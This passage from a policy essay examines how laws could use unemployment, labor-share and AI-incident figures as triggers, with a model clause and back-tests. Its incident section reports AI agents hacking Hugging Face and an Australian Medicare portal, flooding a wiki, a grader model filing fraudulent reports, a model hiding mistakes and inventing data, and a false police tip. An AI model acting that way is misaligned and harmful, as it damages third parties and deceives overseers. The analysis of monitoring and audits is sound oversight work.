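Gimbel instead proposes repairing unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs whatever the reason. Dynan and colleagues also see it as an advantage that the program covers job loss from any cause and already exists. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* also opposes making workers prove that AI took their jobs. It criticizes OpenAI's full paper for proposing help with "industry-specific displacement" and compares that proposal to Trade Adjustment Assistance.

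That US program began in 1962 and helped people who lost jobs because of international trade. Its authorization has lapsed, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot receive its benefits. Searchlight says the program's restrictive eligibility rules limited how many people it helped.

The program's benefits were more successful. Its wage insurance paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000 in the program's last version. Someone who went from a $48,000 job to a $40,000 job could get $4,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that eligibility substantially increased employment and earnings in the short run. A drafter could therefore copy the wage insurance and drop the test of cause.

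The case for AI-specific aid is that ordinary unemployment insurance leaves gaps. Benefits usually replace about half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, but a person whose occupation has disappeared may need longer to retrain. Benefits also end when the person takes a new job, even if it pays badly. A trigger based on the national unemployment rate can miss mass layoffs in one occupation, since 300,000 lost jobs would raise the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. And if AI companies gain from replacing workers, many people will think those companies should pay for the aid.

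Most of these gaps call for different benefits rather than proof that AI was responsible. Anthropic, for example, proposes monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or who can't find a first job after a documented search. For collapsing occupations, Dynan and colleagues suggest looking for signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs, falling employment in an occupation or large pay cuts when laid-off workers find new jobs. A rule could offer wage insurance to anyone laid off from an occupation that has lost 10% of its jobs in two years. It would cover a translator displaced by AI and a factory worker displaced by imports on the same terms. Figures for single occupations are noisy, so such a rule needs a wide margin or confirmation from tax records.

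AI companies can still pay for benefits that don't depend on why a worker lost their job, because a levy can be based on AI use alone.

The cause of unemployment does matter for a rule that restricts AI itself. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 because of a financial crisis. The wider unemployment insurance in Anthropic's second tier would have been appropriate then, but the tier's limits on the pace of displacement would have addressed a problem that did not exist. An unemployment threshold should only trigger an investigation into whether such limits are warranted, and they should take effect only if an independent body finds that AI is a major cause.

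### Choosing an indicator for each decision

| Decision | Suitable indicator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start unemployment benefits | Unemployment rate, first print | Fast, familiar, and closely related to who needs the money |
| Start support for people who have stopped looking for work | Share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, against a fixed base | Shows gradual losses that unemployment misses |
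| Order a review | AI-attributed layoffs, hiring of young workers, employment by occupation, productivity without job growth, quarterly labor share | Early but ambiguous signals |
| Change taxes on capital or begin public investment in companies | Net labor share, averaged over several years | Closely related to the tax base, and the decision can wait |

A fall in the labor share should not trigger emergency payments. The share can fall while workers become better off, as in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached its record low even though hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 1.0% after inflation. It can also rise in a recession if profits fall faster than pay, so the payments might not start when people most need them.

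The review should have consequences, because officials could otherwise ignore a run of bad numbers. Anthropic proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector. The law could require this unit to report within 60 days of any review indicator crossing its threshold, and the legislature to vote on any recommendation.

The labor share is best used to trigger tax changes. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so when income shifts toward capital, the government collects a smaller share of a growing economy. In a scenario of major job losses modeled by Dynan and colleagues, faster growth lowers federal debt by 49% of GDP after 30 years if all the extra income goes to capital, which they assume is taxed at 15%. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if the income went to both capital and labor and the government taxed it at 25.9%, the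 average rate for the top fifth by income.

They also suggest that the government could begin buying shares in companies when capital's share of income passes a set level. They don't specify the level or evaluate the costs, though they think the costs might be modest. Waiting also carries a risk, since Bores and Dynan's group both warn that people who have already gained great wealth from AI will be better able to block such policies. To reduce that risk, a government could start a small investment fund now and use the trigger only to enlarge it.

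For a tax, a multi-year average is slow enough to filter out most quarterly noise. A revision of 0.4 points to one quarter changes a three-year average by only 0.03 points. An annual revision can move many quarters together, however, so the law should recalculate the base as well:

> Each year the Treasury shall calculate the average net labor share for the latest three complete calendar years and for the base years 2023 to 2025, using the same data vintage and methods for both. Self-employed income counts as pay in the same proportion as income in the corporate sector. For each full two percentage points by which the latest average is below the base average, the tax rate on capital income for the next year shall be one percentage point higher, up to five points. The rate may not change by more than one point a year. Later revisions do not change tax already due.

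If the average were 4.5 points below the base, the rate would rise by two points over two years. A method change that lowered both averages equally would have no effect. If software spending kept growing, the net measure would remove much, but not all, of the distortion, so the legislature should still review the formula every few years.

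## Triggering action on counts of AI incidents

Statistical agencies find unemployed people by contacting a sample of households every month. Nobody does the same for AI incidents, so a count includes only those that someone noticed and then reported:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported.

Suppose AI systems cause 40 incidents in a year, companies detect half of them, and they report half of those. The count of reported incidents is 10. If the number of actual incidents doubles, the count rises to 20. It also rises to 20 if there are still 40 incidents but companies start detecting all of them.

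Detection can change quickly. In 2026 OpenAI searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found a serious incident it had missed (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The company has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026), so it may find more incidents next year even if its models behave better. Automated detection can also fail. In one of OpenAI's cases, from October 6, an AI model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

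### What each source counts

Public databases rely mostly on the press, so they must handle several articles about one event. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page, for example, groups six reports about a Chinese surveillance campaign as one incident. A monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. When OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models could pose high cybersecurity risks, the monitor listed the warning as a hazard under the heading *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). A trigger that counted hazards would have moved closer to firing because a company openly disclosed a risk.

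California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require companies to report "critical safety incidents." The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
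- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is essentially the same.

| Source | What counts | Deadline | Duplicates and later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
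| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm involving AI | None | Editors group reports by event and can add old incidents at any time |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | None | Software groups articles, and new coverage can add entries |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Companies may amend reports, and the public can report the same event |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one occurred | Same as SB 53 |
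| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code | The code asks for follow-up reports until the company resolves the incident |

The narrow state definitions leave out much of what alarmed people in 2026. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, which State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The official count used for a trigger could have stayed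 at or near zero throughout.

The deception category might cover more cases, but the developer is the first to judge whether a case qualifies. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that, during training, added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. People could disagree about whether that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company near a threshold would have a reason to conclude that it doesn't.

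SB 53's reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, requires California's emergency services office to summarize each year the incidents it has *reviewed* since its last summary. An incident from one year may therefore appear in the next year's total, and a backlog of unreviewed reports would make AI look safer. The office must also anonymize the figures, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check for duplicates. New York uses the same arrangement, with its first summary due in 2028, a year after California's.

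### How often chance alone fires the trigger

Even with perfect reporting, the number of incidents would vary from year to year. If incidents happen independently and the expected number of reports is λ, the chance of exactly *k* reports is

*e*^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!,

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Suppose a regulator normally expects 10 reports a year and the law sets a trigger at 15. The table adds a stricter trigger at 20 for comparison.

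| What happens | Expected reports | Chance of 15 or more | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Actual incidents double | 20 | 90% | 53% |
| Incidents double and reporting falls by a quarter | 15 | 53% | 12% |
| Incidents double and reporting falls by half | 10 | 8% | 0.3% |

In the last row, AI has become twice as dangerous, but the trigger is no more likely to fire than before. A stricter threshold avoids most false alarms but misses almost half of all such doublings, even when reporting is unchanged.

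An 8% chance each year adds up to a 58% chance that the trigger fires at least once in 10 years with no real change. The chance of at least one firing is also 58% in a single year if the law applies the threshold separately to 10 companies.

Incidents are also unlikely to be independent, because one flaw can affect many systems. Suppose the 10 expected reports come from an average of two underlying flaws a year, each producing five reports. The chance of at least 15 reports is then the chance of three or more flaws, which is 32%. A law can reduce this problem by counting causes instead of reports, but someone must then decide which reports share a cause. In September 2026, outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).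 These posts could reasonably count as one incident, or as one for each training run involved.

### Incidents that surface months later

OpenAI knew about the wiki posts but did not disclose them publicly until the researchers did. Its new voluntary framework for reporting misaligned behavior began that month with six cases. By October 16 the company had published 19, most of which dated from May or June. A count by publication date would therefore have shown a surge in the autumn instead of the spring, when most of the incidents happened. Counting by incident date is the right way to measure whether AI is becoming more dangerous, but nobody could have calculated that count in the spring. All four cases added in mid-October happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

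One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on June 19. Information Age gives the later dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for public security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
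| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |

If the law had covered the breach, a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before August 12. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53's deadline as 15 days from the incident, although the statute starts the 15 days at discovery. A deadline measured from the incident would be impossible to meet in a case like this one, but the law can require companies to monitor their systems well enough to discover incidents sooner.

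The victim of an incident may not notice it either. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to claim it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

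These disclosures came from companies that looked for incidents and published at least some of them. A developer that keeps poor logs would have a lower count, so a law that used these counts to rank companies by safety would reward poor logging.

### What penalties do to reporting

The best evidence that punishment discourages reports comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory to report safety incidents but guaranteed confidentiality and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported, with exceptions such as accidents and sabotage. Reports rose from about 15 the year before to about 980 in the first year. Reports of aircraft coming too close, which are more comparable over time, roughly tripled to between 40 and 50, although flying had not become three times as dangerous. The law changed several things, so the protection from punishment may not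 explain the whole increase.

Hospitals show a similar pattern. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations, compared eight hospital units in 1996 and found that those whose nurses rated their managers more highly had more recorded medication errors. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safer admitting mistakes. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a high count does not necessarily mean poor performance.

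Better recording can raise an incident count even when incidents haven't risen to match, as police records in England and Wales show. In 2014 the police inspectorate found that forces had failed to record about 19% of the crimes people reported to them, including a third of violent crimes. It attributed this mainly to poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, and partly to pressure from performance targets. Forces then improved their records, and recorded violence more than doubled over the next five years. The national crime survey, which is based on interviews with the public, showed no comparable rise. A trigger based on recorded violence would have fired largely because the police were recording crimes more carefully.

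An AI company would have a strong financial reason not to report an incident if the report could trigger a restriction. The RAISE Act caps the fine for a large developer that fails to report an incident at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, crossing a threshold cost a company $50 million, so fines this small would not deter concealment even if audits caught every case.

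### Germany's emergency brake

Late reports also caused problems for a trigger that Germany adopted during the pandemic. From April to June 2021, a federal law imposed curfews and limits on social contact in any district where the seven-day rate of new COVID cases exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. The restrictions began two days later and ended once the rate had stayed below 100 for five working days in a row.

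Districts had to use the rates as the national public health institute first published them. Cases that arrived late raised the rate for earlier days but did not change whether the rule had applied. Suppose a district's published rates were 97, 98 and 99, and late reports added 5% to each. The true rates were about 102, 103 and 104, so the brake should have started but didn't. The published rates were almost always too low, which made the brake start late and end early.

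Using the first published figure let residents and shops know each morning which rules would apply. A drafter can keep that advantage by setting the threshold at 95 instead of 100 if late reports reliably add 5%, but the delays were less regular than that. An overworked health office falls further behind when cases are rising, so its figures are least complete when the brake matters most. The rate also depended on testing, since a district that tested more people found more cases.

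A 5% correction is small compared with the corrections that late publication causes in counts of AI incidents. A count of OpenAI's June incidents taken on July 1 under a German-style rule would have missed most of those the company has since published.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds that were meant to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. If a disease met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money and the countries would receive it. For a coronavirus, the conditions included:

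- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- at least 250 deaths in eligible countries;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- a case count that was still growing fast enough.

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, but the bonds did not pay out until the second half of April. Every condition had to be met, the waiting period ran until late March, and the growth test then caused a further delay. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people without triggering the bonds, because too few people had died in a second country.

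Each strict condition protected investors from paying for a local outbreak or a false alarm, and lowered the interest that donors paid. But if four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met in time, the chance that all four will be is only 41%. An AI rule that required many incidents, in several countries, with rising severity, would have the same weakness. The bonds' growth test was the least sensible condition, because it could withhold money from countries that had just managed to slow the disease.

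### Better ways to use incident reports

If companies run twice as many AI agents, incidents will probably double even if each agent is as safe as before. Dividing incidents by use gives a rate that corrects for this. When use doubles, the threshold for the count should rise by less than double, because larger counts vary less in proportion to their size. With 20 expected reports, a threshold of 27 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 8%, while a doubled threshold of 30 lowers it to 2% but misses more real declines in safety. A company can also lower its rate by running millions of trivial tasks, so the law should define use narrowly, for example as hours of agent activity with access to outside systems. A rate is a poor guide to total harm, which can grow even as each use becomes safer.

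Incidents should be weighted by severity, so that a false tip doesn't count as much as a fatal accident, but large weights make the total erratic. Suppose a regulator expects 10 minor incidents a year, worth one point each, and a severe one every two years, worth 10 points. The expected score is 15 a year, and the severe incidents account for five-sixths of its variance. The trigger would depend mostly on whether a severe incident happened that year, so the law could just as well use that event as the trigger. Someone independent should also assign the weights, since companies may otherwise rate their own incidents, as OpenAI did when it decided which of its published cases to label "critical."

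**Single verified events.** A law can use one confirmed incident of a specified kind as its trigger, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. Under-reporting affects this kind of trigger less than it affects a count. If eight such incidents happen and each has a 25% chance of being reported, the chance that at least one is reported is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. If the chance for each falls by half, the trigger still fires 66% of the time, whereas the same fall cut the chance of the trigger at 15 firing from 90% to 8%. Because one false report could fire a single-event trigger, an independent body has to verify the event first.

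**Correction for delay.** Suppose past records show that only 40% of incidents surface within three months. If six have surfaced by then, the best estimate of the final number is 6 / 0.4, or 15. The standard error is about six, so the estimate is useful for deciding where to look but too imprecise for an automatic restriction. The 40% figure will also change whenever companies improve their monitoring.

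**Random audits** let an auditor estimate how many incidents companies leave out. If an audit finds 20 reportable incidents and the company had reported five of them, the reporting rate is about 25%, so 10 reports imply about 40 incidents. With only 20 cases, one standard error either way puts that estimate between roughly 29 and 65. Sampling raw logs at random would not work because incidents are too rare. OpenAI has published 19 cases after searching billions of runs. The auditor should instead sample episodes that a company's monitors have flagged, and plant some known incidents in the logs to measure how many the monitors miss.

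**Penalties for concealment.** Audits are more useful if companies gain nothing by hiding what an auditor might find. The law can make the difference explicit:

> A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours of discovering it owes no fine for that incident, unless it caused the incident deliberately or recklessly. This does not limit claims by people the incident harmed. A developer that knowingly conceals an incident owes up to 2% of its annual revenue. Adding facts to an earlier report is not evidence of concealment.

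The last sentence protects honest corrections, as the earlier clause on compute figures does. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies amend their reports, but a better rule would require them to. Even when a reported incident is forgiven, lawsuits can still punish negligence, and the regulator can still order the company to fix the problem. These remedies are a response to some critics, who will object that forgiveness lets negligent companies off lightly.

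### Whether a count should bind

The weaknesses described above are the reason to let a count open only an inquiry. A rise can reflect more harm, more use, better detection or more honest reporting, and investigators can tell these apart in a way no formula can. An inquiry also costs much less than a halt to AI development, so an 8% annual chance of a false alarm, or about one every 12 years, would be acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues similarly expect incident reports to reveal problems that existing authorities can often deal with, and to show where regulators need new powers.

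People who want binding consequences worry that nobody will act on incident reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the law's incident reports will have. In the Medicare breach, where no rule forced anyone to act, a detailed warning took nine days to get from a government inbox to the prime minister's office. An inquiry can take years, and a government friendly to the industry can decline to open one.

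That is a good reason to make the inquiry itself automatic. When the count crosses its threshold, the law can require the regulator to begin an inquiry within 14 days, give it immediate access to the companies' logs, and require it to publish its findings and a decision within 90 days. Companies would still have some reason to hide incidents to avoid an inquiry, but much less than if the count led straight to a restriction. A verified event of the most serious kind can justify an automatic, temporary hold on the system involved, without waiting for the count to reach its threshold.

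If several years of audits showed that companies reported 90% of qualifying incidents and that this share barely changed from year to year, a rising count would mostly reflect rising harm. A legislature could then reasonably use the count to trigger a restriction.

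## Drafting and testing a complete trigger clause

Unemployment data go back much further than any count of AI incidents, so they suit a worked example. The clause below lengthens unemployment benefits when the national unemployment rate has risen for several months, and requires a review if labor's share of income falls. It is one version of the uniform extension that Anthropic suggests. Extended Benefits would continue alongside it to handle slumps in individual states. Payments start under the Sahm rule, which researchers have tested on decades of data.

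### The clause

> *This text is an illustration that a legislature would need to adapt and test before using.*
>
> 1. **Series and version.** "The rate" means the seasonally adjusted national unemployment rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes to one decimal place. Each calculation shall use only rates from the latest monthly release and shall not round any average.
> 2. **Window and threshold.** States shall pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits once the average rate for the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. The months with that lowest average are the base period, which stays fixed while payments last. The maximum is 26 weeks whenever the latest average is at least 2 points above the base.
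> 3. **Exit.** Payments last for 12 months. If the three-month average reaches 1 point above the base during that time, payments continue after the 12 months until the six-month average is less than 0.5 points above the base.
> 4. **Revisions and errors.** A revision does not change an earlier result or create a debt. If the Bureau admits within two years that a figure departed from its published method, the Secretary of Labor shall recalculate the result, pay anyone underpaid and recover no overpayments.
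> 5. **Missing rates and new methods.** If a rate is missing, the Secretary shall average the other months in the window. If fewer than two rates remain, the program stays as it is for three months, after which the insured-unemployment test in the Schedule may start payments but not end them. After a change of method, the old series applies for 12 months. After that, the current and base rates must both come from the new method or from a linked series.
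> 6. **Certifier.** The Secretary shall certify the result within three working days of each release. Otherwise, the result calculated from the published rates takes effect on the fourth day.
> 7. **Override.** The Secretary may start payments up to 90 days early by publishing evidence that unemployment is rising faster than the rate yet shows. The Secretary may not delay or suspend payments.
> 8. **Avoidance.** If more people are on publicly funded courses than in the base period, the additional number count as unemployed.
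> 9. **Audit.** Each year the Government Accountability Office shall recalculate every result from archived releases and report any fall in the rate that came without a rise in the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs.
> 10. **Labor-share review.** If the Bureau's labor share for the nonfarm business sector, averaged over four quarters, is at least 2 points below its 2023–2025 average in the same release, the Congressional Budget Office shall report within 60 days on the causes and on whether longer benefits are still the right response. The report does not start or stop payments.
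> 11. **Review date.** Three years after payments start, Congress shall vote on whether to replace them with a permanent program. If it does not vote, they continue under part 3.

Small choices of wording or rounding can change the result. According to Sahm, the average was exactly 0.50 points above its low in April 2008, so a clause that said "more than 0.5" would have started payments later. For July 2024, Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, calculated a rise of 0.53 points from the published rates but 0.49 from unrounded ones, and the unrounded figure did not pass the threshold until August. They prefer unrounded rates because rounding adds noise. The clause uses published rates because anyone can check them by hand, but either choice works if the drafter tests the same version that goes into the law.

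The override allows only an early start, and it exists because officials sometimes know more than the data show. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession and the COVID Recession*, point out that in March 2020, before any official figure showed it, it was clear that much of the economy would shut down. They also warn that an unemployment trigger can fire after a supply shock, when extra government spending may mostly raise prices, and suggest that a trigger could include inflation too. Including inflation makes sense for payments to the whole population, but this clause leaves it out because people who lose their jobs in a supply shock need benefits just as much.

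The fallback indicator is the rule from *A better Sahm rule?* (O'Trakoun and Scavette, 2025), which uses the weekly insured unemployment rate. It signaled all seven recessions since 1971, with no false alarms. It relies on benefit claims instead of the household survey, so it could still work if the survey stopped. It cannot be used to end payments, because the insured rate also falls when people exhaust their regular benefits.

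With the labor share at a record low, the drafter should calculate before enactment whether the review would start on the law's first day.

### Testing with the figures of the time

A back-test applies a rule to past years and counts its mistakes. It should use the figures that officials had at the time. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the economist James Hamilton. In January 2002, the published GDP figures gave no clear sign of a recession. By the end of the year, revised figures showed that output had fallen for three quarters in a row in 2001. A GDP trigger tested on the revised figures would seem to have caught a recession that it would have missed in practice.

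A clause can be tested on past data using ALFRED, an archive of old versions of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. For each month, the tester loads the release that was available then, applies the exact words of the clause and records the result. Finally, the tester compares the results with the recession dates set by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body. A law could not use those dates as its trigger, because the NBER has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they began, and 11 months after for the 2008 recession.

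The table shows how many months into each recession three rules gave their signal. Sahm tested the unemployment rule on the figures known at the time, while Michaillat and Saez tested it on revised ones. Michaillat's own method combines unemployment with job vacancies. The last column shows when this method indicated a recession with certainty, using only earlier years to choose the rule.

| Recession began | Unemployment rule, figures known at the time | Unemployment rule, revised figures | Michaillat's method |
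|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | 3 | 6 | Not tested |
| February 1980 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| August 1990 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| April 2001 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| March 2020 | Not tested | 0 | 2 |
| Average for the five recessions from 1980 to 2008 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Misses | None | None | None |
| False alarms | None, 1970–2018 | None, 1960–2022 | One, 2023–24 |

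For the five recessions that all three tests cover, revised figures make the unemployment rule look a month faster than it was. Other differences may explain part of that gap, since Michaillat and Saez used unrounded rates and sometimes dated a signal to the previous month. For the 1973 recession, revised figures make the rule look slower. But Sahm also found that the rule generally triggers a few months later with the figures known at the time than with fully revised ones. Households would wait longer than the table shows, because each month's rate comes out early in the following month.

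Michaillat used current data instead of archived releases because he considered unemployment and vacancy figures to be barely revised. His results show that testing a rule on the same recessions used to choose it can also make it look better. The version he would choose today, using data on every past recession, takes an average of 2.8 months to detect the recessions since 1978 with certainty. The versions chosen using only data from earlier years took 4.8 months.

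Counts of false alarms also vary. A summary of Sahm's 2019 proposal states that the trigger "never would have incorrectly signaled a recession" in 50 years, but the Congressional Research Service lists a false alarm in 1976. The Richmond Fed (2025) cites a Dallas Fed economist who found at least four since 1950. The number depends on the years covered, the data version and whether a signal shortly before a recession counts as false, so a test report should specify all three.

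Sahm's dates can test only when payments start, so we need to check separately when they would end. In 2008 the base would have been 4.5%. A year after payments started, average unemployment was 8.5%, four points above the base, and payments needed only one point to continue. According to Dynan and Elmendorf, unemployment stayed above 6% for six years in total, so payments would have continued long after Extended Benefits ended in 2012. Some legislators would think that too long, which is one reason for the vote after three years.

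The false alarm of 2024 shows why the clause needs the 12-month limit. The base would have been 3.6%. FRED's reading had fallen back by February 2025, but mostly because the 12-month low had risen. Average unemployment was still about 4.1%, half a point above the base, so payments could have continued for years under the six-month test alone. Part 3 would have stopped them after a year because the average did not reach 4.6%. But a slow rise in unemployment could fail the same test. AI might cause job losses of that kind, which the labor-share review could still detect.

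### Too few recessions to trust a perfect record

The unemployment rule caught every recession from 1960 to 2022, but there were only nine. A rule that catches 72% of recessions would still catch nine out of nine about 5% of the time, since 0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05. This calculation also overstates the evidence for the rule, because it assumes nobody chose the threshold to fit these recessions. Michaillat and Saez explain that 0.5 points is the lowest threshold that would have avoided false alarms in the period.

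Anyone who tries enough rules will find one that fits the past. Michaillat built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and vacancies, and 1,028 of them identified every recession since 1929 without a false alarm. None of those used unemployment alone. He then compared 34 ways of choosing among rules with perfect past records by applying each to later episodes, and choosing the rule that had warned earliest worked worst.

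The rule that Michaillat and Saez published in September 2024 also had a perfect record back to 1929. It gave a 48% chance that a recession had already begun, but the NBER never declared one.

The threshold also works poorly in other countries. *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026), an OECD study of 32 countries, set a separate threshold for each country. Even so, the rule caught only about two-thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its signals were false. According to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), the Sahm rule identified 4 of 11 Japanese recessions.

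A drafter can reduce the danger by choosing the threshold before looking at the most recent episodes, then testing it on them. Trying nearby values also helps. If 0.5 would have performed far better than 0.4 or 0.6, its good record may be luck.

### Combining two indicators

Suppose each of two indicators gives a false alarm in 10% of normal years and detects 80% of real problems. If their errors are independent, a rule that triggers only when both indicators signal a problem has a false alarm rate of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and detects 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of real problems. A rule that triggers when at least one does has a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and detects 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

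Errors often have a common cause, however. If the correlation between two indicators is ρ and each fires with probability *p*, then

chance that both fire = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The table compares independent indicators with indicators that have a correlation of 0.5. The last column assumes that the problem is real in one year out of 10.

| Rule | False alarms | Detection | Share of alarms that are real |
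|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 10% | 80% | 47% |
| Both, independent | 1% | 64% | 88% |
| Both, correlated | 5.5% | 72% | 59% |
| Either, independent | 19% | 96% | 36% |
| Either, correlated | 14.5% | 88% | 40% |

Correlation between the two indicators halves the benefit of combining them. Requiring both cuts false alarms from 10% to 5.5%, compared with 1% if the indicators were independent. Accepting either raises detection from 80% to 88%, compared with 96% under independence.

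Unemployment and vacancy figures come from separate surveys, and their misleading jumps usually happen at different times. By requiring both to worsen, Michaillat and Saez could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 points without adding false alarms between 1960 and 2022. Their rule signaled recessions an average of 0.8 months after they began, compared with 2.1 months for unemployment alone. Using separate surveys protects against sampling errors, but not against unusual economic conditions that affect both indicators, as in 2024, when both pointed to a recession that did not happen.

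The model clause uses one indicator because granting a benefit by mistake does little harm. The case for requiring two is stronger when the clause triggers a costly restriction on AI, although a company could then avoid the restriction by keeping just one indicator below its threshold, as Nvidia did in 2022.

### Four stress tests

Most AI triggers will have few or no past episodes to test against, but drafters can still use invented cases to check whether the wording works. The cases below apply the model clause to a base rate of 4.0%, so payments start when the three-month average reaches 4.5%.

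| Test | What happens | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large revision | The average is 4.5% and payments start. The Bureau later lowers it to 4.3%. | Payments run for the full 12 months and nobody owes money. Later tests use revised figures for both periods. | A state stops payments or asks for money back. |
| New method | Unemployment is steady at 4.2%, but a new survey method shows 4.6%. | Nothing starts. The old series applies for a year, and the base then becomes 4.4%. | Payments start because of the new method. |
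| Missing release | The rate is 4.4% in September, missing in October and 4.6% in November. | The average of the two months is 4.5%, so payments start. | An official reuses September's rate, gets 4.47% and refuses to pay. |
| Deliberate push | Unemployment is heading for 4.5%. The government moves 340,000 jobseekers onto courses, and the Secretary does not sign the certificate. | Part 8 adds the jobseekers back, and payments start on the fourth day. | The rate falls to 4.3%, nobody has found work and no payments start. |

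In the last test, the labor force is 170 million and 7.65 million people are unemployed, a rate of 4.5%. Moving 340,000 unemployed people onto courses removes them from both counts, so the official rate falls to 4.3% (7.31 million / 169.66 million). The correction depends on a reliable monthly count of people on courses, so the tester should also check who produces that count and how soon it is available.

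The people who would run the program should take these tests, because a drafter already knows what the words are supposed to mean. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes exercises for AI oversight in which one team attacks and another responds. To test the clause, two benefits offices could separately work through the same invented data releases while a third team looks for lawful ways to avoid paying. If the two offices reach different answers, the wording needs work. For a compute threshold, the third team would play a company trying to train the strongest model it could without crossing the threshold.

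### Changing the threshold later

Any threshold may need to change, but the people it affects will want the change when it helps them. A government facing a large benefits bill might discover that 0.5 points is too sensitive just as unemployment reaches 0.4. The procedure should therefore set the timing in advance:

1. An independent panel reviews the threshold every four years, on a date set in the law. Neither the government nor a regulated company can bring the review forward or postpone it.
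2. The panel publishes the false alarms, misses and delays that the old and proposed values would have produced on archived data.
3. A new value takes effect 12 months after the panel adopts it. If payments are already under way, the old values apply until they end.
4. Between reviews, an independent expert may correct the threshold only for an error or a change of method. The correction lapses at the next review unless the panel adopts it.

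The 12-month delay works for unemployment because nobody can reliably predict the rate a year ahead. It works less well for compute, because a company can plan a training run around the date. The law could apply the stricter of the old and new thresholds to any run that starts within a year of the change.

Mehta suggests reviewing AI reporting rules at least once a year, with a separate route for emergencies. That pace suits AI better than a four-year cycle. Mehta also borrows "guided discretion" from banking, where regulators set a requirement themselves but must respond publicly to a standard reference number. The panel could likewise start from a new threshold calculated by formula and publish its reasons for any departure.

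Mehta also proposes that oversight powers expire unless the legislature renews them, so that a later government cannot simply inherit and misuse them. This is a reasonable safeguard for powers over companies, but it would be dangerous for benefits, which could expire during a recession.

### Checklist for a reviewer

| Question | The draft fails if |
|---|---|
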